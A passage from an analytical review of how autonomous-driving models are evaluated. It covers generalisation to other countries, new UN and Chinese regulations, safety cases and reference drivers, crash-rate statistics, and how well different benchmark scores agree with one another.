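Learning by trial and error can't be the full explanation, because NOMAD's planner also practised that way in Boston and still did much worse in Singapore than with the local map. It had started as an imitation of Boston drivers, and the training method kept its driving close to theirs. No study has changed these three things one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

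TerraZero's planners also have a large advantage over a camera-based model because their map includes the direction of each lane. A planner that has learned to follow the lane direction can drive on the left the same way it drives on the right. A camera-based model has to work out the direction from road markings, signs and other cars, all of which may also look unfamiliar. TerraZero is good evidence that driving on the other side needn't be a problem for the planning part of a system, but it doesn't show whether the perception part would supply the right information.

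### Camera-based models abroad

Results from camera-based models are less encouraging, but harder to interpret. According to Wang and colleagues, *RoCA* found that both L2 error and collision rate rose substantially when planners moved to a new city without further training. These open-loop results show that the plans got worse, but not whether the cause was the scenery, the layout or the local driving style.

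AlpaSim's challenge and Waymo's rare-event test could help fill this gap, but AlpaSim's official ranking and the reported Waymo scores don't separate familiar places from unfamiliar ones.

Fail2Drive provides the best controlled evidence here that camera-based models depend on familiar details, since six of its seven learned models use cameras. But all its tests take place in one simulated town, so it changes the situation and not the country. GeoDrive-Bench covers real countries and tests models that could serve as the basis for a VLA. A VLA built on one of them might inherit its gaps in local knowledge, although developers would train it further on driving data. Answering a question about a Japanese stop sign correctly also doesn't show that a model would stop at one.

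In 2025, Wayve, a British company that develops end-to-end driving models, published its own account of driving in 500 cities. Wang and colleagues conclude from it that a large model can drive in a new city without local training if the city is similar enough to those in its training data, but that cities with very different traffic still require local driving data. They say companies usually expand by collecting such data and then retraining, and give the example of Waymo, which announced in April 2025 that people would drive its cars in Tokyo to gather data.

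Wayve's claim is plausible, and real roads include everything that the tests with maps leave out. But a company that reports on its own drives chooses the routes and decides what counts as a success. The claim is also hard to test because it covers only cities that are "similar enough". Unless the company says in advance how it measures similarity, it can treat good drives as evidence that the model generalises while attributing bad ones to the city being too different.

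## Safety evidence from regulation and public roads

A company that wants to sell or run automated vehicles usually has to satisfy a regulator, who can require the company to state in advance where and when its system is meant to work. This leaves the company less freedom than Wayve had when it judged its own drives in 500 cities. Regulators also assess the whole vehicle, including its backup systems, and any remote staff, whereas most benchmarks test only the model that plans the path.

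### What goes into a safety case

The main document is usually the safety case. A maker seeking approval for a car that drives itself on city streets at up to 50 km/h, when visibility is at least 100 m, might claim in its safety case that the car avoids pedestrians who step onto a crossing. The maker would split this into smaller claims: the sensors detect the pedestrian early enough, the planner brakes in time, and the car slows down or stops if a camera fails or the fog thickens. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence.

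Existing benchmark results are often poor evidence for such claims. *Lost in Fog* tested Alpamayo R1 at a simulated visibility of about 100 m, as in this example. But it measured distance from the human driver's path, not collisions, so it can't support the claim about braking.

Tests are only one part of the evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the new United Nations rules on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists simulation, track tests and road tests alongside the safety case and a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding hazards, approving releases and dealing with problems. An authority audits these procedures because a test covers only one version of the software, which the maker may replace a month later. With an end-to-end model, retraining to fix one fault can change how the car behaves in any other situation.

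The maker must also show that its simulator is good enough. Draft UN guidance includes a framework for judging the credibility of simulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. WA-JEPA passed 68% of turns in one neural simulator and 9% in another, so a maker free to choose its simulator could pick the one that gives the better result.

Under the UN draft, the maker has to report what happens on the road after approval. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, describes three kinds of report: prompt notification of critical events, short-term reports on significant and critical events, and periodic reports on wider trends.

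The European Union already had rules of this type for fully automated vehicles. According to the legal text on EUR-Lex, these systems are too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone, so the manufacturer must also document that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

### The competent and careful driver

Both the UN rules and China's new standard require an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This driver is hypothetical and better than average, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If human drivers as a whole had 4 injury crashes per million miles and competent and careful ones had 2.5, a system with 3 would be safer than average but would not meet the requirement.

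A British proposal of May 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), describes two ways to apply the idea. A manufacturer can compare its system with a reference driver, a model of how a good driver would respond to the same danger. Or it can check whether the system behaves as a good driver would, for example by slowing down beside parked cars that could hide a child.

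An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, defines a simple reference driver model for cases where another vehicle cuts in. The modeled driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Deceleration then rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and a van cuts in at a steady 70 km/h, so the gap closes at 8.3 metres per second. The reference driver uses up

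- 9.6 m before starting to brake (8.33 × 1.15)
- 4.5 m while the braking force builds up
- 2.4 m at full braking, until the two speeds match

The total is about 16.5 m. If the van leaves a larger gap, the reference driver avoids the crash, so the automated car should avoid it too. If the gap is smaller, a crash doesn't show that the car is worse than the reference driver.

The result depends heavily on the assumed reaction time. Adding half a second would raise the total to about 20.7 m, and crashes at gaps between 16.5 and 20.7 m would then count as unavoidable. The model also uses fixed reaction times and assumes good grip, so it can't show how a careful driver would cope with fog or a wet road.

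Waymo's reference driver is a model of a sober person who always watches the danger. In research that Waymo published in 2022, this model avoided 62.5% of a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes, and Waymo's driving system avoided 75%. Simulating the same crashes for both is fairer than comparing a robotaxi's record with that of all other drivers. But with so few crashes, the gap could easily be due to chance, and Waymo built both the model and the driving system.

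The UN guidance leaves the choice of method open. Under another proposal on GlobalAutoRegs, makers would explain how they apply the concept and allow for national differences, and no single approach would count as better. Consumer Reports objects that the comparison is insufficient without objective criteria. I think this objection is right when it comes to comparing products, because two makers could each meet the requirement with a different imaginary driver.

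### The United Nations rules

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-regulation forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Their legal status is more complicated than news reports generally suggested by describing them as adopted. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (CTV News) explains that the forum approved identical rules in two votes because two international agreements cover vehicle regulation.

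Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is still formally a draft. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, at the end of January 2027.

Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that the United States has joined. It doesn't bind drivers or car makers directly. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, explains that each country is expected to start adopting some or all of such a regulation into its own law. A country that decides it can't do so gives written notice of the reason.

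Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and two classes of light vehicle. It applies only to systems that perform the whole driving task, so it excludes driver assistance, which a person must supervise throughout.

There is no pass mark comparable to a benchmark score. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, also notes that there is no single performance metric.

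There are good reasons to base approval on a safety case rather than a fixed official test. Developers trained their models on NAVSIM's score once it became important, and they would presumably do the same with an official test. A safety case can also cover weaknesses particular to one vehicle, which a common test might miss. However, the public can learn very little from approval about which of two approved cars is safer.

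The approach also depends on a competent person reviewing the safety case. In Europe, an authority examines a vehicle before its maker can sell it. In the US, makers mostly certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA investigates defects afterwards. Consumer Reports warns that US safety cases could become a paperwork exercise unless the law also requires an independent assessment.

In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, FIA welcomes the rules but considers them a beginning, not definitive validation of the technology. In November 2026 China, the EU, the US and four other parties proposed at least two rounds of amendments to the rules, with the last drafts due by January 2029. GlobalAutoRegs lists end-to-end systems among the topics for the working group's meeting in The Hague in December 2026.

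### China's mandatory standard

On 30 July 2026, China issued GB 44721-2026, a safety standard for autonomous driving systems that takes effect on 1 July 2027 and replaces a voluntary standard from 2024. It covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems but excludes automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). At Level 3, the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. Within its operational design domain, a Level 4 car doesn't depend on a person taking over.

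The check has three parts, according to *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards. Assessors review the company's safety procedures, audit the safety case, and have a third party run confirmatory tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on roads. IGARR's *China* (2026), which summarises a March 2026 version, lists much the same steps.

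According to the Chinese motoring column *自动驾驶技术的安全性如何？* (车市新探, 2026), the safety case must contain a hazard analysis, the limits of the operational design domain, plans for handling faults and the test data, among other things. The column also reports that makers may not use delivered cars as a test platform and must validate every function before delivery. That would rule out releasing an unfinished function to customers and improving it with data from their drives.

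China's standard is closer to a conventional test than the UN rules are. According to SESEC, it has requirements for specific scenarios, clearer distinctions between Level 3 and Level 4, and tests adapted to Chinese traffic. But the companion standards for the confirmatory tests matter at least as much for comparing models, because they determine what a car has to do and how often it has to succeed.

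Two other Chinese projects are more relevant to end-to-end models. Both appear in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide whose compiler used language models to prepare it and warns that it isn't authoritative. The first, which China published for comment in September 2026, is a draft mandatory test of whether automated vehicles obey traffic rules. A proposed revision of the road-traffic law would require a qualified institution to run such a test before a maker could produce or import an automated vehicle.

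The second is a set of six draft guidance documents from November 2026. One covers testing driving systems with end-to-end architectures, and another covers developing end-to-end models. Comments are open until 10 December. The documents would not be mandatory, but they are the closest thing here to an official test method specifically for these models.

### What UL 4600 and the ISO standards add

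UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, helps makers and assessors find gaps in a safety case. It lists many hazards and questions to consider and requires independent assessment, but it sets no driving test or pass mark. ISO 34502, which covers scenario tests, groups dangers by whether they arise in perception, traffic or vehicle control, so glare, a sudden cut-in and an icy road would fall into different groups. ISO 34503 provides a common way to describe an operational design domain, and ISO 34504 provides a common way to label scenarios. If benchmark designers used these labels, a maker could at least tell which test cases fall within its domain.

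### Bad weather, reasoning and other countries

Neither the UN rules nor GB 44721-2026 seems to require a score for perception in bad weather, the quality of a model's reasoning, or driving in an unfamiliar country. No such score appears in the UN session reports, NHTSA's outline of the draft, or the summaries of the Chinese standard.

The UN draft requires a system to detect relevant objects and events and respond to them within its operational design domain, so a manufacturer whose domain includes fog has to provide evidence that its system can do this in fog. But the manufacturer chooses what evidence to provide. The public seems to want a more definite requirement. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, and another 20% somewhat supported it.

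The rules concern what the car does, and the summaries contain nothing about written explanations. A VLA that drives safely but produces poor explanations could therefore pass. That seems acceptable for approval, but it could cause problems after a crash. Under guidance from September 2026, Chinese courts can require companies to hand over automated-driving records needed to find the cause. If those records included the model's explanations, a judge might take them as the reason the car acted, although the studies of Alpamayo and ORION show that such explanations can be false or have little to do with the action.

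Under the UN system, one country can accept another's approval without repeating the assessment, even though the evidence behind it may not apply as well there. The driving system must obey traffic rules within its operational design domain, and the guidance proposals mention national differences. But when Switzerland asked whether one paragraph on authorities' powers also applied to the country receiving an approval, the British representative answered that it applied only to the country granting it. China's traffic-rule test would provide some of the missing local evidence for cars entering China, but passing it would provide no evidence about driving in Japan or India.

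Outsiders will also find the results hard to compare. Safety cases include design details that companies usually keep confidential, and the summaries contain no mention of a requirement to publish test results in a common format. A regulator may eventually be able to tell which vehicle handles fog best, but outsiders will know only which vehicles were approved.

### Crashes per million miles

The public can see crash data more easily, at least in the US, where NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance. To compare a fleet with human drivers, researchers need a rate:

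crash rate = number of crashes / millions of miles driven

reduction = 1 − (fleet's rate / human rate)

Consumer Reports wants companies to report miles driven as well as crashes, because a crash count means very little without mileage. If a fleet had 40 injury crashes in 50 million miles, its rate would be 0.8 per million miles, which is 80% lower than a human rate of 4. Consumer Reports also wants each crash report to state whether the car was outside its operational design domain, whether something had failed, and whether remote staff were involved.

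Waymo has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. Its 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles without a driver in the car, up to the end of January that year, and compared them with human figures for the same locations, road types and vehicle types. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than human drivers did (95% confidence interval 87–99%). None of the 11 crash types examined showed a statistically significant increase.

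This is much stronger evidence of safe driving than any simulator score in the research literature, because it comes from real roads and counts actual injuries. But it covers earlier software, in a few cities Waymo chose, on roads where Waymo was ready to operate. Matching by location helps, but it can't make the result apply to a snowy city without a Waymo service. The comparison is also with ordinary drivers rather than competent and careful ones.

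Severe crashes are rare, so the figures for them are less certain. If human drivers would have had 10 serious-injury crashes over the same distance and the fleet had two, the estimated reduction would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 28% to 98%. Deaths are rarer still, at roughly one per 80 million miles on American roads, so even a very large fleet needs years of driving to support a firm claim about them.

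Crash rates also measure the whole service rather than the driving model alone. A robotaxi may have lidar, detailed maps and remote staff, none of which a camera-only research model has. Staffing levels also vary. Shanghai's rules of October 2026 require one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three cars with permission. A low crash rate under such rules is partly due to human supervision.

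Some company claims can't be compared because they are about different quantities. 车市新探 reports that Pony.ai's robotaxis in Shenzhen have about a tenth of human drivers' accident rate, that NIO's safety system reduced accident losses by 25.2%, and that XPeng's second-generation VLA reduced the measured collision rate by 16.2%. The column doesn't explain how Pony.ai matched its human drivers, or what XPeng compared its VLA with. XPeng's figure is the only one about a VLA, so it would be especially useful to know whether it comes from customers' cars, test drives or simulation.

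### Glare, dust and a stopped school bus

Official investigations describe real faults, so they offer a way to check whether the benchmarks test the right things.

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system whose recent versions Tesla describes as end-to-end neural networks. The investigation followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect poor visibility and respond properly.

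Most existing tests would probably not have revealed such a fault. NAVSIM's harder test set, navhard, excludes scenes with lens flare, one of the conditions most like those in the crashes. Bench2Drive includes pedestrians and varied weather, but it reports results by driving skill rather than by weather, so a model could fail in a few low-sun scenes and still rank well. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* combines glare with closed-loop driving, but only in three short tasks, none of which tests pedestrian avoidance.

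Researchers could build a better test from existing parts. They could run a Bench2Drive pedestrian scenario with clear images, then repeat it with increasing glare or dust and record the level at which the car no longer brakes in time. They would also need to check whether the car slows down or warns the driver as its view gets worse, which a perception score doesn't measure.

The regulations discussed above wouldn't have covered this system because a person must supervise it. China regulates Level 2 driver assistance through a separate standard, GB 47955-2026.

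The second case concerns school buses. American states generally require drivers to stop for one that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, while many other countries have no such rule. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported more incidents, including some after Waymo had changed the software. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct their software.

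On NAVSIM, a car that passed a school bus with its stop arm out could get full marks, because neither version of the score includes a check for stop arms. The car would probably score higher than one that waited, because it would make more progress.

GeoDrive-Bench is more relevant because it tests knowledge of local rules in six countries, including the US. A question about a stopped school bus could show whether a language model knows the rule. But Waymo's cars also had to recognise the situation and stay stopped, which a multiple-choice question can't test. China's proposed traffic-rule test is closer to what was needed, although an American version would have to cover the differences between states. The later incidents in Austin show why makers should also repeat the test after each software update.

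Waymo's crash statistics showed little sign of this fault, because a car can pass a school bus many times without hitting a child. A regulator that looked only at injuries would have had to wait until someone was hurt to detect it.

### NVIDIA's Halos and who checks it

Car makers also rely on safety frameworks from their suppliers. In March 2025, NVIDIA announced Halos, a combined safety system for its vehicle hardware, software and development tools. On 21 October 2026, it added Halos SAFE, a framework for evaluating automated driving. According to 界面新闻's *英伟达推出自动驾驶安全评估框架* (2026), a Chinese news report, the framework combines simulation, software and hardware tests, road tests and fleet monitoring in one process. Its standard scenarios and numerical measures are supposed to produce evidence that an assessor can trace to its source.

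That could spare makers from combining results from tools that use different scenarios and definitions, and assessors from working out whether those results are compatible. If several makers used the same Halos SAFE scenarios, their results might also be comparable. But 界面新闻 doesn't mention pass marks or a plan to publish results by vehicle. If the results stay private, a shared process would help the carmakers that are NVIDIA's customers more than people choosing between their cars.

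NVIDIA does some of the checking itself. Its safety report describes an inspection laboratory that examines partners' systems on NVIDIA's vehicle computers. The laboratory applies standards for electronic faults (ISO 26262), hazards that arise when nothing is broken (ISO 21448), cybersecurity and AI safety. ANAB, an American accreditation board, has accredited the laboratory under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies.

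Accreditation is evidence that the laboratory is competent to inspect against the listed standards. It doesn't mean that ANAB has tested any particular car, and NVIDIA still has a commercial interest in its partners' success. Halos SAFE is newer than the accreditation the report describes, so that accreditation doesn't imply approval of the new framework.

NVIDIA also supplies the driving software. Volvo plans to use the Alpamayo software stack, and Mercedes-Benz is using NVIDIA's platform to develop Level 3 and Level 4 driving. NVIDIA has also released AlpaJudge, a model that evaluates driving. If carmakers used it to assess Alpamayo, the same company would have supplied the driving software, the model evaluating it and the inspection laboratory. AlpaJudge would need at least a comparison with human annotators like the one Foutter and colleagues made for Gemini, preferably with annotators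 NVIDIA doesn't choose.

The ride-hailing company Bolt has also selected Alpamayo and hopes to deploy at least 25,000 Lucid vehicles with Level 4 driving in Europe. It plans to start in 2027 by collecting driving data in Madrid, once regulators allow it. European authorities will then have to decide how much of NVIDIA's evidence to accept and which tests to repeat.

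## Where the scores agree and where they conflict

A manufacturer that combines recorded drives, simulation and road tests in one safety case needs to know how well a good result on one predicts a good result on another. The answer also affects testing costs, because recorded drives are the cheapest of the three.

### Displacement error

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang and colleagues collected published results for planners scored on both recorded drives and Bench2Drive. They calculated rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures rank the methods in the same order, −1 if they rank them in reverse order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Since a smaller displacement error is better, an error measure that predicted the Driving Score well would have a correlation near −1 with it.

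Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 between error and Driving Score across seven methods, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The data come from *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025). UniAD has the smallest error, at 0.73 m, but the second-lowest Driving Score, at 37.72. The Hydra-NeXt method has an error of 0.92 m and the highest Driving Score, at 65.89.

The correlation of −0.36 appears to be a mistake, because the seven published pairs of numbers give −0.14. Adding TCP-Traj, the eighth method in the original table, changes the correlation to −0.42. With so few methods, none of these values is distinguishable from zero, so the conclusion that displacement error is a poor predictor still stands.

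### PDMS

NAVSIM's PDMS, which scores a plan on collisions, road departures, progress and comfort, did much better. The table gives scores and ranks for the eight methods that have both results.

| Method | PDMS | Rank | Driving Score | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 1 | 83.02 | 2 | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 2 | 89.15 | 1 | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 3 | 66.77 | 5 | 4 |
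| VADv2 | 89.3 | 4 | 76.15 | 3 | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 5 | 73.86 | 4 | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 6 | 61.71 | 6 | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 7 | 59.95 | 7 | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 8 | 45.81 | 8 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8. For n methods, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 48/504, or 0.90.

The two correlations come from largely different sets of methods and different Bench2Drive protocols, so they aren't entirely comparable. But both sets include UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt. PDMS ranks these three in the same order as the Driving Score, while displacement error ranks them in the reverse order.

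With only eight methods, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1, by a standard approximation. The highest PDMS in the sample is 93.5, so it provides little evidence about newer planners that score above 95. The evidence for the extended score, EPDMS, is weaker. Only five methods in the study have both an EPDMS and a Driving Score, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.40. The other four methods rank in the same order on both scores, so all of the disagreement comes from SafeDrive.

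A more basic limit is that developers train a separate version of their planner for each benchmark, using real recordings for NAVSIM and CARLA data for Bench2Drive. The 0.90 therefore suggests that a good design tends to do well on both after training for each, but it doesn't show that one trained model's NAVSIM score predicts how that model would drive in a simulator.

### Why SafeDrive drops

*SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest exception. It describes a planner that generates many possible paths and estimates each path's risk of hitting each nearby road user at each moment. On NAVSIM, the planner had only 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes, which gave it the best collision score of the eight methods (99.5), but its Driving Score on Bench2Drive was only 66.8.

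Wang and colleagues attribute the conflict between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores to excessive caution. They argue that NAVSIM rewards a planner for keeping well away from everything, while Bench2Drive multiplies its score by 0.70 each time it drives too slowly.

This explanation conflicts with their choice of data. They say they used scores from the Bench2Drive protocol, which moves the speed penalty out of the Driving Score. *SimLingo* (2025) and *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describe the protocol the same way.

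SafeDrive wasn't especially slow on NAVSIM either. Its progress score of 84.3 was the third highest of the eight, ahead of VADv2 (82.3) and Hydra-NeXt (81.8). It also did better than these two on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. A trade-off between safety and progress therefore can't explain why both planners beat it on Bench2Drive.

Slow driving could still lower the score indirectly, because a car that stalls may not finish its route. *Comfortably Stuck* reports a correlation of 0.85 between speed relative to other traffic and the Driving Score across its eight models. But Kim and colleagues give no speed figure for SafeDrive on Bench2Drive, so it is unclear whether it stalled. The one failure they illustrate is a collision with a pedestrian getting out of a stopped vehicle.

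The appendix to *SafeDrive* lists "Too Slow" among the penalties in the Driving Score. Kim and colleagues may have copied CARLA's standard list without applying the penalty, but if they did apply it, SafeDrive's score isn't comparable with the others. Hydra-NeXt gains eight points when the penalty is left out, and a similar gain would lift SafeDrive to about 75 and fourth place. The correlation would then be 0.95. In that case, slow driving would explain part of the conflict, but most of it would come from mixing two protocols.

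Differences between the separately trained versions of SafeDrive may also explain the result. The NAVSIM version used three cameras and planned four seconds ahead, while the Bench2Drive version used four cameras and planned three seconds ahead. Wang and colleagues excluded two other methods, RAP and LEAD, because their benchmark versions differed in similar ways. Without SafeDrive, the correlation for the remaining seven methods is 0.96.

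Faults in the training data may also matter. Li and colleagues found that teaching Hydra-MDP to predict rule-based safety scores helped less on Bench2Drive than on NAVSIM. They think this is probably because vehicles disappear at random from Bench2Drive's recordings, so a path through a nearby car can count as safe if the car vanishes before the collision. SafeDrive also learns to predict collisions, so it could have learned from the same bad examples, but nobody has tested this.

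### Safety against progress

Among the parts of PDMS, progress had the highest correlation with the Driving Score, as the table shows. The last column leaves out SafeDrive.

| Part of PDMS | All eight methods | Without SafeDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Staying on the road | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Progress is the best predictor of the Driving Score only when SafeDrive is included. Without SafeDrive, staying on the road predicts the score at least as well. Collision avoidance is still the weakest predictor of the three, but all eight methods score between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so very small differences decide their order. Its low correlation therefore isn't evidence that avoiding collisions matters less in closed-loop driving.

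Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler score that multiplies the collision, road and progress scores and ignores time to collision and comfort. It had the same correlation of 0.90. They conclude only that current planners score too similarly on the two omitted checks for them to affect the ranking, not that the checks are useless.

PDMS trades safety off against progress, so a planner that crashes more can score higher. For a planner that averages about 90 out of 100, preventing one collision per 100 scenes would add about 0.9 points to the average, while raising the progress score by one point would add about 0.4. A progress gain of about 2.3 points would therefore offset one extra collision per 100 scenes.

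DriveSuprim ranks above SafeDrive even though its collision score of 98.6 implies at least 170 at-fault collisions in the test set, nearly three times as many as SafeDrive. It ranks higher because its progress score is 91.3, compared with 84.3 for SafeDrive and 87.5 for the human driver.

DriveSuprim also does better on Bench2Drive, where it finishes 60% of routes without an infraction, compared with 42% for SafeDrive. This gives some support to NAVSIM's ranking, but a success rate doesn't distinguish crashes from stalls. Wang and colleagues recommend adding a slow-driving penalty to NAVSIM. Their data don't strongly support this, because the planner they use as an example has a better progress score than two of the planners that overtook it in the ranking.

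### Larger models of the same kind

Open-loop results are more useful for comparing models that differ only in scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models at Waymo with the same basic design, from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving. More computing power for training lowered the open-loop loss, which measures how well a model predicts recorded movements.

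After a short extra round of training to follow a route, the models were tested in 30-second simulated scenes. Ten times a second, the planner generated 128 possible paths, chose one, and drove the first tenth of a second of it. A scene counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or less progress than the human driver did. The number of failures fell along with the open-loop loss.

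Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted the planners to be about equally assertive, which largely removes the differences in driving style that complicate comparisons between published methods. Their definition of failure also makes agreement with the open-loop loss more likely, because two of its three conditions measure how closely the car's progress matches the human's, and the loss rewards imitation too. A result for collisions alone would be stronger evidence about safety.

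Waymo's study, by Baniodeh and colleagues, didn't test whether this relationship holds across different architectures, although Wang and colleagues say it showed the relationship breaking down. Baniodeh and colleagues trained only one family of models. They cite other researchers for the finding that open-loop scores transfer poorly between different kinds of model, and suggest that differences in architecture, size and training objective could be responsible. Their planners also received processed data about roads and traffic instead of camera images, so the result may not hold for end-to-end models.

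*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that two other kinds of planner, one that imitates human drivers and one trained by reinforcement learning, also drove better in simulation with more training data. The imitation planner's performance levelled off at around 20,000 scenes. Each trend covers only one kind of planner, so neither shows that an open-loop score could rank one kind against the other.

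### One simulator against another

Agreement is not guaranteed even between closed-loop tests. Gao and colleagues' results for seven models on three neural simulators, in their work on Lao Siji, give these rank correlations:

- AlpaSim and Odyssey: 0.71
- HUGSIM and Odyssey: 0.64
- AlpaSim and HUGSIM: 0.21

Seven models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and two of the models had trained in AlpaSim. Still, the weakest correlation is far below the 0.90 between PDMS and the Driving Score, even though the same seven models drove in all three simulators. The simulators use different scenes and scoring rules, so two closed-loop tests can measure quite different skills.

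A very high NAVSIM score does not guarantee good results in AlpaSim. WA-JEPA has the highest EPDMS on navtest in Rao and colleagues' comparison, at 91.7, but it scored zero in 245 of Gao and colleagues' 433 AlpaSim drives.

### Seeing and deciding

Tests of perception can't replace tests of driving, because models don't always use what they detect. *Comfortably Stuck* reports that UniAD handled perception and prediction well but that its planner made little use of the results.

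Kim and colleagues tested the effect of better perception by replacing the image-processing part of two planners with one that detects objects and maps the road better. DiffusionDrive's PDMS rose only from 88.3 to 88.6, while SafeDrive's rose from 89.6 to 91.6, so the benefit of better perception depends on the planner.

For VLMs, the evidence comes from *Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark previously called AutoDriDM. It has 6,650 multiple-choice questions about images from three driving datasets. The questions cover objects (such as which one matters most for the next decision), the wider scene (such as the weather or roadworks) and decisions (such as the best action). Two experienced drivers answered each question independently, and a third person settled disagreements.

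Tang and colleagues then checked whether each model's perception and decision scores were correlated. Most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2. For Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation between scene and decision scores was as low as −0.23 in high-risk scenes.

When answers are scored as right or wrong, a correlation of 0.2 can reflect a useful difference. Suppose a model identifies the key object in 60% of scenes and chooses the right action in 50%. With a correlation of 0.2 between the two, it would choose correctly in about 58% of the scenes where it identified the object and 38% of those where it didn't. It would still choose wrongly in about 42% of the scenes where it identified the object. With a correlation near zero, it would choose correctly at almost the same rate whether or not it identified the object.

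Across the 11 models, however, the average object and decision scores have a rank correlation of 0.68, and GPT-4.1 is first on both. A perception test can therefore help identify the better VLMs, but it can't show whether a model will decide correctly in a particular scene. The models were scored only on their answers and did not have to drive.

### Which test can replace which

The table covers the main comparisons, including some from the tests of reasoning, bad weather and local traffic rules.

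| Available result | Result to predict | Can it stand in? |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | Driving Scores of different methods | No |
| Open-loop loss | Simulated failures within one model family | Yes, for Waymo's planners |
| PDMS | Driving Scores of different methods | Only as a rough filter |
| Score in one neural simulator | Score in another | No |
| VLM's answers about objects | Its decisions in the same scenes | No |
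| Agreement between text and path | Whether the text influences the path | No |
| Answers or single plans from degraded images | Closed-loop driving in bad weather | Not established |
| Answers about local rules | Driving in that country | Not established |
| Simulator score | Safety on real roads | Not established |

A developer could reasonably use PDMS to discard a planner that scores 84 when others score 92. Choosing between planners at 91.6 and 89.3 requires a closed-loop test, as the results for SafeDrive and VADv2 show. Even that test may not settle a close result. Wang and colleagues put the variation between Bench2Drive runs at about five points, much more than the 0.6 to 0.8 that Zhang and colleagues measured for their own systems.

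The last pair matters most for safety, but the evidence for it is indirect. Cao and colleagues found that a planner scored almost the same on rendered images as on real ones, but this tests only the images, not the simulated traffic, brakes or delays. Baniodeh and colleagues raise the question of real-world performance in their introduction but report no results beyond simulation. Waymo's crash record covers a complete commercial service, while most of the benchmark scores are for research models that don't carry passengers.

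A direct comparison would run the same version of a model on real roads and in a simulated reconstruction of the same drives. The most useful result would be whether the model fails in the same places, because the two crash rates can match by accident, for instance if the simulator makes pedestrians too easy to avoid and junctions too hard.

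## What a comparable standard would need

No existing score can replace all the others, so a common standard would have to put every model through several tests under the same rules. Most of the parts already exist in separate benchmarks. The harder questions are how many test cases are enough, how to combine the results, and who should run the tests.

### What the maker declares

Before the test, the maker states the model's operational design domain. The host (the organisation that runs the test) then tests the model throughout that domain. Otherwise, a maker could dismiss a bad result in fog by saying afterwards that the car was never meant to drive in fog. Makers and hosts could describe the domain using the vocabulary of ISO 34503. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), a paper on recognising driving conditions with VLMs, also cites ISO 34505, a 2025 standard on evaluating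 scenarios and generating test cases.

The maker would also need to declare its sensors, since a model can do badly just because the test cameras differ from the ones it trained with. *ReactBench-AD* shows how large this effect might be. It added a standing pedestrian to recorded scenes, at the point the car would reach in two seconds, and compared each model's plans with and without the pedestrian visible. On recordings from NVIDIA's own camera layout, seeing the pedestrian raised Alpamayo 1.5's share of safe plans by 36 percentage points, though 62% were still unsafe. On NAVSIM recordings, where the model received only three front cameras and frames at unfamiliar intervals, the gain was 18 points. The scenes and the exact safety measure also differed, so the cameras may not explain the whole gap.

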